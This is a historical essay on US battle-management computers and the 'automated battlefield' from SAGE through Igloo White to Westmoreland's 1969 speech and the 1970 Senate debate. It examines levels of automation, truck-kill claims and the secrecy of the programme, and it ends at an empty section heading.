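# Battle management computers and the automated battlefield in US military planning, 1969 to 1990

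## Command, computers and US military planning after Vietnam

Battle management computers help a commander assess a situation, compare possible plans, issue the chosen one and track its progress. The United States worked on them throughout the later Cold War, in an effort that grew out of the Vietnam War. The Air Force had dropped sensors along jungle roads in Laos and used computers to direct bombers against the trucks the sensors detected. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, predicted an "automated battlefield" on which sensors, data links and computers would find targets and direct fire. Over the next two decades the armed services tried computers in artillery units, army headquarters, fleet command posts and warships. The most ambitious plans were for defence against nuclear missiles, where a person might have no time to make decisions.

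These machines differed a good deal in how much of a decision they automated. Breaking command into its parts makes them easier to compare.

### The command cycle and SAGE

Soldiers use the phrase "command and control" for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Much of it is a repeating cycle of detecting, identifying, deciding, ordering and checking the result. For example, a radar detects an aircraft, and an operator identifies it as friendly, hostile or neutral. A commander decides what to do, and a staff officer turns the decision into an order for a particular squadron. The radar picture or the pilot's report then shows whether the order worked.

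By 1970 computers were used in nearly all of this. The best example is SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network for defending North America against bombers. Its origins lay in the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. The Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for help, and the university set up a laboratory for the purpose. According to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the existing radars stood so far apart that a low-flying bomber could find a clear path to almost any American city. More radars, placed closer together, could close these gaps, but only if their reports could be combined fast enough to send up fighters.

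In SAGE, radars sent their data over telephone lines to direction centres, each responsible for one sector of the country. *Sage*, a late-1950s paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's engineers, described a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and a program of 75,000 instructions. The computer combined the radar reports into a single map, calculated the position and velocity of every aircraft, and generated guidance for interceptors. In one early trial it sent steering commands straight to the autopilot of a B-26. The pilot sighted the target and let the autopilot finish the interception.

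More than a hundred officers and airmen still worked at consoles in each centre. They pointed a light-sensing gun at the screen to pick out aircraft and give them identification numbers. Everett and colleagues explained that people recognised some patterns faster than any computer of the day. "Most important", they wrote, people had to make the tactical judgements, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. So the machine did most of the detecting and checking and much of the ordering, and supplied flight plans to help with identification, but an officer decided whether to attack.

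That division arose partly from how programmers then wrote software. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became an influential patron of computing research, pointed out in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that a program could branch according to its own results, but "all the alternatives must be foreseen in advance". An unforeseen case stopped the process until somebody extended the program. Engineers could foresee what tracking an aircraft would involve, but they could not list everything that a stray bomber might turn out to be.

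SAGE never faced a real raid, so it is hard to say how well it would have worked in war. In trials from November 1955 to January 1956, 24 of the 62 interceptors sent against 50 attacking aircraft succeeded. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built the system, reports that by 1957 the success rate in tests against American bombers was close to 100 per cent, as long as the number of interceptions stayed within what the system could direct. Real attackers would have tried to exceed that limit. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that the main threat had already moved from aircraft to missiles when the network became fully operational in 1963.

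### Why planners wanted more automation

The first motive for automation came from the Vietnam War. More than 58,000 Americans died in it, and opposition at home made any plan that exposed large numbers of troops politically risky. In 1973 Congress let the draft lapse. The services now had to attract volunteers and pay them enough to stay, so using a machine in place of a person saved a wage as well as keeping someone out of danger. Some of the savings came from routine work. Defense Secretary Brown (1980), in *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1981*, told Congress that consolidating and automating the military's message centres would save $10 million a year.

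Europe supplied another. American planners expected that a major war would begin with a Soviet-led attack on West Germany, and there the other side had more of nearly everything. In a briefing on the ground forces in Central Europe, the CIA (1976) gave these figures:

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 790,000 | 950,000 |
| Divisions | 25 | 58 |
| Tanks | 9,000 | 18,400 |
| Artillery pieces | 2,600 | 5,600 |
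| Anti-tank guided missile systems | 3,380 | 1,460 |

The same briefing called the overall position a "rough balance". Most NATO divisions were larger than the Pact's, NATO had more than twice as many anti-tank missile systems, and its aircraft flew further and carried more. A year later the CIA (1977) weighted each side's divisions by the quality and quantity of their equipment. With either American or Soviet weightings, the Pact's lead fell from 2.24 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, which was still large. *National Intelligence Estimate 11-14-75* (1975) had judged that Moscow meant to keep a visible numerical edge in divisions, tanks, artillery and combat aircraft.

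The United States chose not to match these numbers and instead bought better weapons, which increasingly meant computerised ones. Goodman (1996), in *The Information Technologies and Defense*, describes a policy of fielding systems that outclassed their Soviet counterparts, with cost a secondary concern. The policy suited the United States because its civilian electronics industry was advancing rapidly, while the Soviet economy was bad at moving technology between military and civilian factories. When Brown asked for $57 billion for research, development and procurement, he cited the "growing quantitative disparity" between the two sides' deployed weapons. A smaller force could hold only if it found its targets sooner and wasted fewer shots, so it needed a faster command cycle as well as better weapons.

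Speed had been a worry since the 1950s. An Air Force film about SAGE warned that fast bombers might arrive before anyone had worked out their tracks (transcript, Computer History Museum, 2017). By 1983 the worry had spread to every kind of combat. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme in machine intelligence. Its plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), argued that faster and longer-ranged weapons had quickened the pace of battle while commanders' staffs had grown large and slow. Those staffs had to gather information, work out several courses of action (candidate plans for the commander to choose from), compare them and write up the chosen one in detail. Enemy deception and camouflage gave them more possibilities to consider, and they had less time to do so.

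One weakness of this argument is that machines had caused part of the overload. DARPA itself observed that the crew of an aircraft, tank or ship received more information as sensors and weapons became more complex. The Pentagon also already had a computerised system for national command, the World Wide Military Command and Control System, and its record weakened the case for automation. Brown conceded that its computers were adequate only for peacetime business, and he wanted further automation to cope with the volume of messages in a crisis. In the late 1970s, after a long series of failures, the Pentagon asked about thirty academics, including anthropologists and sociologists, to suggest how to make the system work. Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, puts much of the blame on organisation, which faster computers would not have fixed. Each service had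 developed its own part to suit itself, and observers repeatedly described the result as a federation of systems.

### How an expert system reasons

Even a well-run computer had the weakness that Licklider had described. DARPA gave an example from a recent war that it did not name. One side had a radar programmed to track aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to beat it. It sent four aircraft in a group, which split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could reprogram the radar. Programmers at home took several days to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown out.

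DARPA's hope for such cases was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions by applying many if-then rules taken from human specialists. The programmer interviews, say, an experienced air defence officer and writes down how that officer reasons. Four invented rules for a ship's air defence will show how it works:

1. If an aircraft sends no friendly identification signal and matches no filed flight plan, then it is unidentified.
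2. If an aircraft is unidentified and is flying towards the ship at more than 400 knots, then it is a possible threat.
3. If an aircraft is a possible threat and is within 100 miles, then recommend sending a fighter to look at it.
4. If an aircraft is a possible threat and a fighter pilot reports that it carries missiles, then recommend alerting the ship's own missile crews.

Suppose the radar picks up an aircraft 80 miles away, heading for the ship at 450 knots. It sends no identification signal, and the computer has no flight plan for it. At first only rule 1 applies, because rule 2 requires an aircraft already listed as "unidentified", which no sensor measures. Rule 1 adds "unidentified" to the program's list of facts, so both conditions of rule 2 now hold. Rule 2 adds "possible threat", which triggers rule 3, and a recommendation to send a fighter appears on the screen. Rule 4 cannot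 apply until the pilot reports. The programmer did not specify this sequence. The program repeatedly checks its rules and applies any that the current facts satisfy, until no rule can add anything.

This design had two attractions for the military. The program could show its chain of reasoning, so an officer could ask why it wanted a fighter and get an answer in ordinary terms. And a specialist could in principle change its behaviour by adding a rule, such as one that starts a separate track for each aircraft when a group splits up, without rewriting everything else. (With several hundred rules this is less easy than it sounds, because a new rule can set off old ones in ways that nobody intended.)

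The same four rules also show the system's weaknesses. They do not classify an aircraft flying at 399 knots as a threat. If a clerk has forgotten to enter an airliner's flight plan, rule 1 reaches a false conclusion, rules 2 and 3 build on it, and the explanation on the screen is still logical. A human expert might wonder whether a commercial air route ran overhead. The program will check for one only if somebody thought to include that step, so the rules reduce Licklider's problem without removing it. DARPA wrote that expert systems had already matched capable people at analysing situations, but the document was meant to launch a large programme, and laboratory problems are usually better defined than those in battle.

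### Six steps from display to acting alone

The rules above end in a recommendation. A programmer could just as easily have ended rule 3 with "send a fighter", which would make the machine's output an order without changing any of the reasoning.

The standard way of describing such differences comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how a person and a computer might share control of a remote underwater vehicle with a mechanical arm. It set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything until the computer is given the job to carry out. At level 2 the computer helps by working out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out its selection if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person in time to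 stop it, and goes ahead unless stopped. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It always tells the person about it at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only when its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job.

For military command the fine distinctions at the top matter less than one that the scale leaves out. An order takes time to write, and whoever writes it settles details that the commander may never look at. Six steps cover the ground, here with the same unidentified aircraft:

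| Step | What the computer does | Nearest level in Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the aircraft's position, speed and missing flight plan | 1 |
| Recommend | Lists possible responses or proposes sending a fighter | 2 to 4 |
| Draft the order | Writes out which fighter goes, on what heading and at what height | Between 4 and 5 |
| Send it after approval | Transmits the order when an officer presses a key | 5 |
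| Act unless vetoed | Transmits the order after, say, 30 seconds if nobody objects | 6 |
| Act alone | Transmits the order at once | 7 to 10 |

A program on the first two steps is a decision aid, which informs or advises a person who then chooses. Delegation in the strict sense begins at the fifth step, where an order can go out without anyone having approved that particular case. A single system can occupy several steps at once. SAGE calculated tracks by itself and, after an officer had committed an interceptor, could send steering commands without approval for each turn, but for identification it did little more than display information. Whether a system was "automatic" therefore has to be judged task by task. The right step may also change suddenly. DARPA reported that commanders worried especially about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to war, when the rules of engagement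 (the standing orders on when and against whom to use force) may change quickly.

People may not remain in charge even when the machine stays on the lower steps, because a recommendation involves a choice of what to show and how to word it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which traces military decision aids back to the 1970s, lists framing effects among their dangers and cites a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Subjects were asked to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but the share fell to 22 per cent when it was described as leaving 400 to die. The label "possible threat" in rule 2 could as truthfully read "probably an airliner off its route", and an officer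 might well respond differently. The subjects were students answering a questionnaire, so the experiment does not establish how large the effect is among trained officers.

Wood and colleagues also point to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. The organisation of work makes this worse. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. An operator who has agreed with the computer all month is poorly prepared for the moment when it is wrong, and may have little time to check. The aircraft in the example needs nearly eleven minutes to cover its 80 miles, long enough to query the flight plan by radio. A missile at 600 knots covers 20 miles in two minutes. If the query takes three, the officer can still approve or refuse, but cannot find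 out in time which is right.

People sometimes overrule computers, as American officers did when their warning systems falsely indicated nuclear attacks in 1979 and 1980. Those officers could check other sensors. An officer whose whole picture of the battle comes from the computer that produced the recommendation has much less information to check it against.

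## Igloo White, the computer-directed bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara no longer believed that bombing North Vietnam would stop it from supplying the war in the South. The supplies travelled down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, rivers and footpaths that ran through the mountains of southern Laos and eventually totalled about 4,000 miles. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops to block the route. A group of university scientists called the Jasons instead backed a barrier of mines and air-dropped sensors, with aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected.

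*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that the scientists expected the barrier to cost about $800 million, not counting aircraft. They also warned that the enemy would learn to trick the sensors and would find routes that had none. The Air Force had the sensor network working by late 1967 under the code name Igloo White. From November 1968 to the spring of 1972 it supplied targets for seven successive bombing campaigns, all named Commando Hunt. These campaigns included every aircraft that attacked the trail, and many of the crews found trucks for themselves. Some of the disagreement about results comes from confusing Igloo White with Commando Hunt.

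### From a vibration to a bomb

The most automatic kind of attack was code-named Commando Bolt. Suppose a convoy is driving south through Laos on a January night in 1970.

Officers at the Infiltration Surveillance Center, the system's headquarters at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, chose busy stretches of road, and fighter-bomber crews dropped up to four strings of sensors along each. A string had three to six sensors about 660 feet apart. Some sensors lodged nose-first in the soil and picked up vibrations, while others hung from trees by their parachutes and transmitted sound. The sensors sent radio signals automatically as trucks passed, but operators could also switch newer models on and off to save their batteries.

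The signals are too weak to reach Thailand, so an EC-121 aircraft circling overhead receives and retransmits them. The relay is automatic too, but specialists on board can read the signals themselves if the link fails.

At Nakhon Phanom, two IBM 360/65 computers stored the signals and matched each one to the known position of its sensor. An intelligence officer, the "strike nominator", watched the results on a console that updated once a minute. *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of Edwards's (1996) book on Cold War computing, describes the track as a white "worm" moving across a map grid. The officer had to judge whether the worm was a convoy, because thunder and animals, even frogs, could set off the vibration sensors. He could ask a colleague to switch on a microphone near the suspected convoy and listen for engines. Mistakes were still possible, and Colonel Lee Burcham, who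 ran targeting at the centre in 1968, recalled that voices on the tapes might belong to the Saigon police, picked up through radio interference.

Once satisfied, the officer has the computer work out when the convoy will reach one of several aiming points that the staff plotted in advance. For example, if the lead truck sets off neighbouring sensors 660 feet apart in 45 seconds, it is travelling at 10 miles an hour and will reach an aiming point two miles ahead in 12 minutes.

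A strike controller, usually an experienced fighter pilot, radioed a waiting F-4 with the point where the trucks were expected and the time they should cross it. The crew entered both into a small onboard computer, which gave the course, height and speed needed to bomb that point on time. They navigated by loran, which fixes an aircraft's position by timing radio signals from ground stations. The F-4 scattered small bomblets over the whole area because nobody knew exactly where the trucks were. "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground", Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). The bomblets' fragments could puncture a radiator, tyre or fuel tank but did little other damage.

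Edwards and Nalty disagree about the aircrew's role in the attack itself. Edwards writes that the centre's computers could also release the bombs, so that the pilot "might do no more than sit and watch". Nalty describes crews who entered the data themselves and flew the course their own computer gave them. In both accounts, people on the ground had already chosen the convoy, so the computers had no delegated authority to attack.

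Edwards says that the process from first signal to explosion normally took no more than five minutes, whereas Nalty says that processing sensor reports at Nakhon Phanom alone took ten or fifteen. A truck going 10 miles an hour travels two and a half miles in fifteen minutes, which explains why the officers aimed at a predicted position instead of the last known one.

### How much of the bombing the sensors directed

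Commando Bolt was an exception. During the first campaign, which began in November 1968, controllers at the Nakhon Phanom centre could call in strikes directly. But mountains interfered with their radio contact, and pilots preferred to deal with other fliers. Within months the Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in Saigon that ran the bombing, moved most of the work to officers in a C-130 transport circling over Laos. General David Jones, who served as its vice commander, later complained that the "sensor business" had been "trying to run the show". After the move, most sensor information went to the Saigon headquarters, which ordered the strikes, and the officers in the C-130 coordinated them. The centre could still alert the C-130 directly to fleeting targets. Some strikes also needed approval from the American embassy in Laos, which checked for friendly patrols near the target.

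Edwards's statement that in most cases no American saw the target may hold for Commando Bolt, but it does not fit the bombing as a whole. In the dry season of 1969–70 the Air Force credited Commando Bolt with about 1,050 of the just over 10,000 trucks it counted as destroyed or damaged by all aircraft. AC-130 gunships, which carried their own night-vision equipment and mostly found their own targets, claimed about 3,400. Of the 159 aircrew and staff officers who answered a Seventh Air Force questionnaire after the first campaign, 27 per cent named the sensor network as the main influence on their mission planning, while 56 per cent named visual reconnaissance.

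### How the Air Force counted trucks

Official claims for Igloo White, as Edwards reports them, came to more than 35,000 trucks destroyed. He puts American losses at 300 to 400 aircraft. Nalty gives figures for three dry seasons, when most of the traffic moved:

| Dry season | Trucks claimed as destroyed or damaged | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,009 | 56 |
| 1969–70 | 10,032 | 60 |
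| 1970–71 | 20,926 | 11 |
| Total | 36,967 | 127 |

The truck totals are close, but Nalty's include damaged trucks and trucks hit by aircraft that the sensors did not guide. The gap in aircraft losses is harder to explain. The table leaves out the rainy seasons, the early trials and the final campaign of 1971–72, but these would have to account for more than 170 further losses to reach even Edwards's lower figure.

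Edwards also reports that American operations along the trail created 13,000 civilian refugees, more than 5 per cent of the region's estimated population. He considers the number conservative because it comes from the Air Force.

The truck count rested mainly on aircrew reports. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, said that if a truck "didn't blow or burn", it was not a kill. Crews had to apply this seemingly strict rule at night, often through haze and smoke, while gunners were shooting at them.

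Attempts to check the claims often failed to confirm them. In the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance aircraft flew at dawn to photograph the wrecks, and in the first six weeks they confirmed 7 of 103. The Air Force had some reasonable explanations. Maps of southern Laos could be wrong by several thousand metres, and bad weather sometimes delayed the flights by a day or more, which gave the North Vietnamese time to drag wrecks into the jungle. But the analysts did not lower their totals. The following season, gunship crews tried to videotape their attacks. Interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits on trucks, and some of the trucks that were hit may have survived.

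The North Vietnamese learned to fool both the sensors and the people counting destroyed trucks. A vibration sensor could not distinguish a truck from anything else that shook the ground in a similar way, so they drove animals along the trail. They played recordings of truck engines near the microphones and hung buckets of urine in the trees, which set off a chemical sensor meant to detect people. To deceive pilots, they built fake truck parks out of wood and canvas and put cans of fuel in the shells of wrecked trucks. When gunfire lit the fuel, the blaze blinded the attackers' infrared equipment and looked like a burning truck, which the Air Force took as evidence of a kill. The number of claimed kills that were decoys is unknown.

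In April 1971 the staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee pointed out that the Air Force's claimed truck kills for the previous year far exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The staff added that most American officials privately discounted the claims by about 30 per cent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 per cent.

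The size of North Vietnam's truck fleet is weaker evidence against the Air Force's claims than it seems, because claims add up over a year and lost trucks can be replaced. The Soviet Union and eastern Europe were building an estimated 50,000 trucks a month. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian whom the magazine quotes, later found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He acknowledged that this did not prove the claims and showed only that they were not absurd. The dawn photographs and the videotapes are better grounds for doubt, because they were used to check individual reports.

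### What each truck cost

Edwards estimates that Igloo White cost nearly $1 billion a year, or at least $100,000 for each truck claimed. Four years at that rate, divided by 35,000 trucks, comes to about $114,000. A higher figure may be fairer, because Defense Secretary Melvin Laird spoke of $1.5 billion a year for attacking the trail in southern Laos, which seems to include the aircraft whose crews made the claims. The table shows the cost per truck at both annual figures, and how it changes if some of the claims were false.

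| Share of claims that were true | Trucks | Cost per truck at $1 billion a year | Cost per truck at $1.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35,000 | $114,000 | $171,000 |
| 70 per cent, the officials' usual discount | 24,500 | $163,000 | $245,000 |
| 25 per cent, the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency discount | 8,750 | $457,000 | $686,000 |
| 7 in 103, the dawn photographs | 2,400 | $1.7 million | $2.5 million |

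The bottom row is probably too harsh, since a strike may have destroyed a truck even if no wreck was found. A truck and its load were usually worth a few thousand dollars at most, and North Vietnam's allies supplied the replacements. Even by the Air Force's own numbers, the United States spent far more than the value of what it destroyed.

The campaign's aim was to keep supplies out of South Vietnam, and truck losses measured this only indirectly. General Jones said that the campaign could in principle have been completely successful without destroying a single truck. The Air Force also tried to measure how much got through. Early in 1969 its analysts thought that the enemy in South Vietnam needed 43 tons a day for normal operations. They later estimated that 18,976 tons got through in the six months of the 1969–70 dry season, or about 105 tons a day, although by then they believed that the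 enemy needed more than this and was drawing on stockpiles.

Official estimates for 1970–71 were that only 11.7 per cent of some 60,000 tons of supplies got through, or around 39 tons a day. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later put the share at about a quarter, which would be more than 80 tons a day. The official figures could therefore be used to argue that the bombing had succeeded or that it had failed, depending on the year and the analyst.

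Momyer preferred to judge the bombing by events, and noted in its favour that the enemy launched no major attack in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving and South Vietnam was vulnerable. But the CIA had looked at the fighting after the first campaign and attributed the enemy's shortages mostly to ground operations and poor organisation inside South Vietnam. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded with tanks and artillery, and some of the tanks had come all the way down the trail undetected. Nalty concludes that the bombing only inconvenienced the enemy.

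### Information pathologies and the closed world

The military historian Martin van Creveld offered one explanation for how so much information produced so little understanding. *Command in War* (1985), which Edwards quotes at length, traces the centralisation of American command after 1945. Better communications and computers made it possible to direct distant forces from Washington. Fear of an accidental nuclear war made tight control seem necessary, and cost-benefit analysis encouraged managers to pool resources and coordinate everything from the top. In Vietnam, civilian officials in the Pentagon even specified individual bombing targets, the weather in which pilots could fly and the pilots' qualifications. Van Creveld called the results "information pathologies". Headquarters collected more and more data, but the system for handling it made it harder to act effectively and to see the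 fighting accurately.

Edwards sees Igloo White as a regional version of the same problem. The staff at Nakhon Phanom worked in air-conditioned rooms with maps, grids and worms, and judged the campaign by statistics that the system itself generated. This is part of his larger thesis about the "closed world" of Cold War America, a way of thinking and a set of machines in which every conflict belonged to one global struggle that the United States could watch and control from the centre. Computers supported the closed world by running control systems such as Igloo White and by making it natural to think of world politics as a system that engineers could manage. Edwards therefore considers the system's "outputs" partly rhetorical, because a figure for trucks destroyed helped to persuade people that the war was under control, whether or not the figure was accurate.

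The handling of the dawn photographs fits this account well, because outside evidence did not change the counting system. But Igloo White was less closed than Edwards suggests. From the first campaign onwards, the CIA disputed the figures. General George Brown, who commanded the Seventh Air Force for two years, warned against judging progress by truck kills. Brigadier General Chester Butcher, who ran the surveillance centre in 1969–70, doubted that Commando Bolt had been as effective as the Air Force claimed and said that the sensors only confirmed "what we already know".

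There was also a simpler reason to keep bombing the trail, because President Nixon was withdrawing American troops and needed to hold off a North Vietnamese offensive while they left. Bombing was the main means available, so officials had a motive to accept the optimistic figures even if they had never believed in global control by computer.

### Khe Sanh and the case for the sensors

The sensors had their clearest success away from the trail. In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, in the north-west corner of South Vietnam. The Air Force had just begun testing whether the sensors could detect soldiers on foot in Laos, and it stopped the trial to send the sensors to Khe Sanh. The defenders used them to track the besiegers' movements and choose targets for artillery and aircraft. The Marines had strongly opposed McNamara's barrier, but Air & Space Forces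 Magazine reports that even they considered the sensors very effective. The base held out until a relief column arrived in April.

Conditions at Khe Sanh were much easier for the system. The North Vietnamese had massed around a known point, and the base's own guns could fire at them without waiting for an aircraft. A false alarm there wasted a few shells. In Laos, the convoys were spread over a road network that kept growing, by one or two miles a day at the height of the bombing, and the sensors covered only the roads the Air Force had found.

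Even so, the sensors had some value in Laos. They worked in darkness and in weather that grounded photographic aircraft. If bombers had cut a road and sensors further along still detected trucks, analysts could infer that the North Vietnamese had built a bypass and roughly where it was. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, thought the devices had been of "great value" for gathering intelligence, though he called the decision to spend so much on them debatable. The evidence for this more modest claim is stronger than the evidence for the claim about 35,000 trucks.

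Recent writers tend to treat the campaign as an early warning about relying on data to run a war. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment essay, calls it "at best, mildly successful" and easy for the enemy to fool. The essay places the campaign in a tradition that began with the bombing theorists of the 1920s, who hoped to defeat an enemy by systematically destroying its industry. According to the essay, NATO had built its own sensors and computers to find Soviet forces and supply lines by the end of the Cold War, without conclusive evidence that such targeting worked.

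The essay also draws on van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which saves time and labour, and efficacy, which achieves the purpose of the war. The truck claims illustrate the difference. They more than tripled between the first dry season and the third, yet a year later North Vietnam was able to mount its largest offensive since 1968.

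## Westmoreland's automated battlefield and the Senate inquiry of 1970

By the time of that offensive, the Army had spent more than two years trying to turn the jungle sensors into a general way of fighting. General Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, set out the idea on 14 October 1969 at a luncheon of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin senator who attacked wasteful military spending, had the speech and several trade-press articles about the programme printed in the Congressional Record of 13 July 1970.

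### Finding, destroying and supporting

Westmoreland began with a frustration from Vietnam, where his troops had helicopters and plenty of artillery but often could not find the enemy. He said they won whenever they engaged the enemy, but too often the enemy chose when to fight or slipped across a border before the battle could develop. He described the Army as "not quite a giant without eyes", but thought the comparison had some truth in it.

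Westmoreland faulted armies for long neglecting intelligence and supply while they worked hard at moving, shooting and communicating. He therefore divided land combat into three jobs. Aircraft, radars, night-vision devices and unattended sensors would find the enemy. Artillery, aircraft, tanks and infantry would destroy him. The third job, support, consisted of communications that could show a commander the whole battlefield down to single platoons, and supplies delivered by air, in some cases directly from the United States.

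The boldest part of the speech concerned fixing, which means pinning an enemy in place until artillery or aircraft can hit him. This usually takes a lot of infantry. Westmoreland argued that a commander who always knew where the enemy was, and could fire at once, would not need ground troops to hold him there. A company walking at two miles an hour covers 880 feet in five minutes, so if the guns take that long to fire, shells aimed at its last known position land far behind it. If they can fire within 15 seconds, the company has moved only 44 feet.

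Westmoreland said the automated battlefield required surveillance that could track the enemy continually and a first shot that almost always killed. Neither condition was met in Laos. Sensor reports there could take fifteen minutes to process, and in that time a company of soldiers could walk half a mile.

Westmoreland looked forward to battlefields where the Army could "destroy anything we locate", but he did not mention that a commander must also know who the target is. Lieutenant General Harry Kinnard, who had taken the Army's first helicopter-borne division to Vietnam, had been more careful in *Army* magazine two months earlier. He wrote that equipment could reveal that people were present, but "it cannot tell us which side they are on".

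### What Westmoreland left to people

Westmoreland told the luncheon that machines were already saving manpower in factories, and that he was confident Americans would applaud inventions that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Six months earlier, he had said nearly the opposite at Kansas State University. In that speech, *The role of the U.S. Army in today's world*, Westmoreland (1969) said that the Army's most important characteristic was its dependence on man, and that it was flexible because it "relies on man and not machines".

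The difference is partly due to the occasions. In April, Westmoreland was explaining the Army's place in society to students, and his examples of flexibility included building canals and fighting yellow fever. In October, he was asking scientists and manufacturers to help build new equipment.

Even in the October speech, Westmoreland wanted highly mobile troops to surround an enemy, block his escape and push him into a place where he made a good target. This partly contradicts the argument about fixing, since troops who block an enemy's escape are doing much the same job. Westmoreland claimed only that *large* forces would become less important for fixing the enemy.

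Westmoreland's finished system would be a decision aid, one that "materially assists the tactical commander in making sound and timely decisions". He predicted "automated fire control" but did not propose that a computer should choose when to open fire. Brigadier General Wilson Reed of the Army's Computer Systems Command took a similar position in March 1970. He wrote that the Army's computers did not think for the soldier and only spared him the drudgery of working through procedures that experts had already defined, although experts who define a procedure in advance do some of the soldier's thinking for him.

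### The tests at Fort Hood

Westmoreland also announced a test centre at Fort Hood, Texas, which the Army named MASSTER (Mobile Army Sensor Systems Test, Evaluation and Review). It focused on surveillance, target acquisition and night observation, or STANO. DMS, a market-research service for defence contractors, counted about 100 items on the Army's STANO list, from gunsights that amplified starlight to aircraft quiet enough to approach unheard. The Army planned to link them at Fort Hood with two computer systems it was already developing, one for artillery and one for headquarters. *Business Week* reported in January 1970 that infantry and tank units would join full-scale experiments there that year.

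Much of the work concerned how to organise soldiers around the equipment. The Army could give night-vision devices to all its troops, or to only half of them and have separate units for day and night. Kinnard compared the second plan to American football, in which different players attack and defend, but pointed out that a battlefield has no safe sidelines for the troops who are resting. The Army tested small units with many sensors and special radios in Hawaii and elsewhere. Researchers in California planned field experiments on fatigue and on how to select operators.

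The sensors also produced more data than anyone could use. Lieutenant General George Boylan of the Air Force said the services' ability to collect information was growing faster than their ability to turn it into usable intelligence.

The new methods spread quickly through the Army's training. In March 1971 The Field Artilleryman (1971), the journal of the Army's artillery school, carried three articles on STANO, including an introduction to unattended ground sensors. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, reported in a long and hostile article on the programme that the Army was also forming an experimental division at Fort Hood called TRICAP, for "triple capability". This division, the Army's largest unit for testing automated warfare, still had thousands of soldiers and combined tanks, infantry carried by helicopter, and armed helicopters.

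### Proxmire, Goldwater and the secrecy of the programme

Proxmire brought the programme before the Senate on 6 July 1970. His speech (Congressional Record, 1970) was mostly about money and control. He said the Pentagon had spent some $2 billion on the system, but Congress had never specifically authorised it because it was not an item in the annual procurement bill. Most members of Congress had probably never heard of it, although more than 800 defence contractors had filled an auditorium in January for a classified briefing on its future.

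He also doubted that delicate electronics would survive in the field, citing an infrared night-observation device that he said the military had abandoned because it could not stand rough handling. But *Product Engineering*, a trade magazine whose article he had used, wrote only that the device "failed to develop properly".

Proxmire's most serious objection was that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children. He warned that aircraft might scatter explosives over wide areas and wipe out whole villages, and that the explosives might stay dangerous for years, like old landmines. These warnings treat two different kinds of device as one. A sensor sends a signal to a person, who can still decide against an attack. A mine kills whoever sets it off, without anyone approving that particular death, so it belongs on the highest step of automation, where a machine acts alone.

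The mines were also a large part of the programme. According to DMS, more than half of the money through fiscal 1969 went on ammunition, including mines and laser-guided bombs. Proxmire may have overstated how long the danger would last, at least for one new type of mine. DMS called it a "30-day" mine, which suggests that its designers meant it to expire, though it would have been as indiscriminate as he feared during those 30 days.

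He wanted public hearings on the system, and had sent Defense Secretary Laird a list of questions about its purpose, cost and results in combat. He did not ask the Senate to cancel it, and conceded that it might be a good investment.

Barry Goldwater, an Arizona senator and reserve Air Force general, answered the next day while supporting an amendment to abolish the draft. He argued that the electronic battlefield was one reason the country could manage with volunteers, because the Army, "the great user of men", was coming to depend on it. He also complained that the Armed Services Committee had been unable to hold hearings on the subject because it was so secret, and that Proxmire had now "sprung it".

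On 13 July Proxmire replied that he had used only published material, and that Goldwater himself had put Westmoreland's speech into the *Congressional Record* the previous October and warmly recommended it. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, then said he had first learned of the sensor barrier in Vietnam from a weekly magazine, after the Pentagon had begun spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. He added that an officer at a later subcommittee meeting had refused to discuss the system even in closed session. Goldwater was therefore right about the secrecy, but the secrecy supported Proxmire's complaint that Congress was paying for something it could not examine.

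According to the Oregon Daily Emerald, Goldwater then praised the sensors for helping American airmen and ground forces in Laos, where the United States was not supposed to have ground forces. When Proxmire reminded him of this, Goldwater corrected himself and volunteered that the "real guts" of the system were in Thailand.

### The closed hearings and the cost

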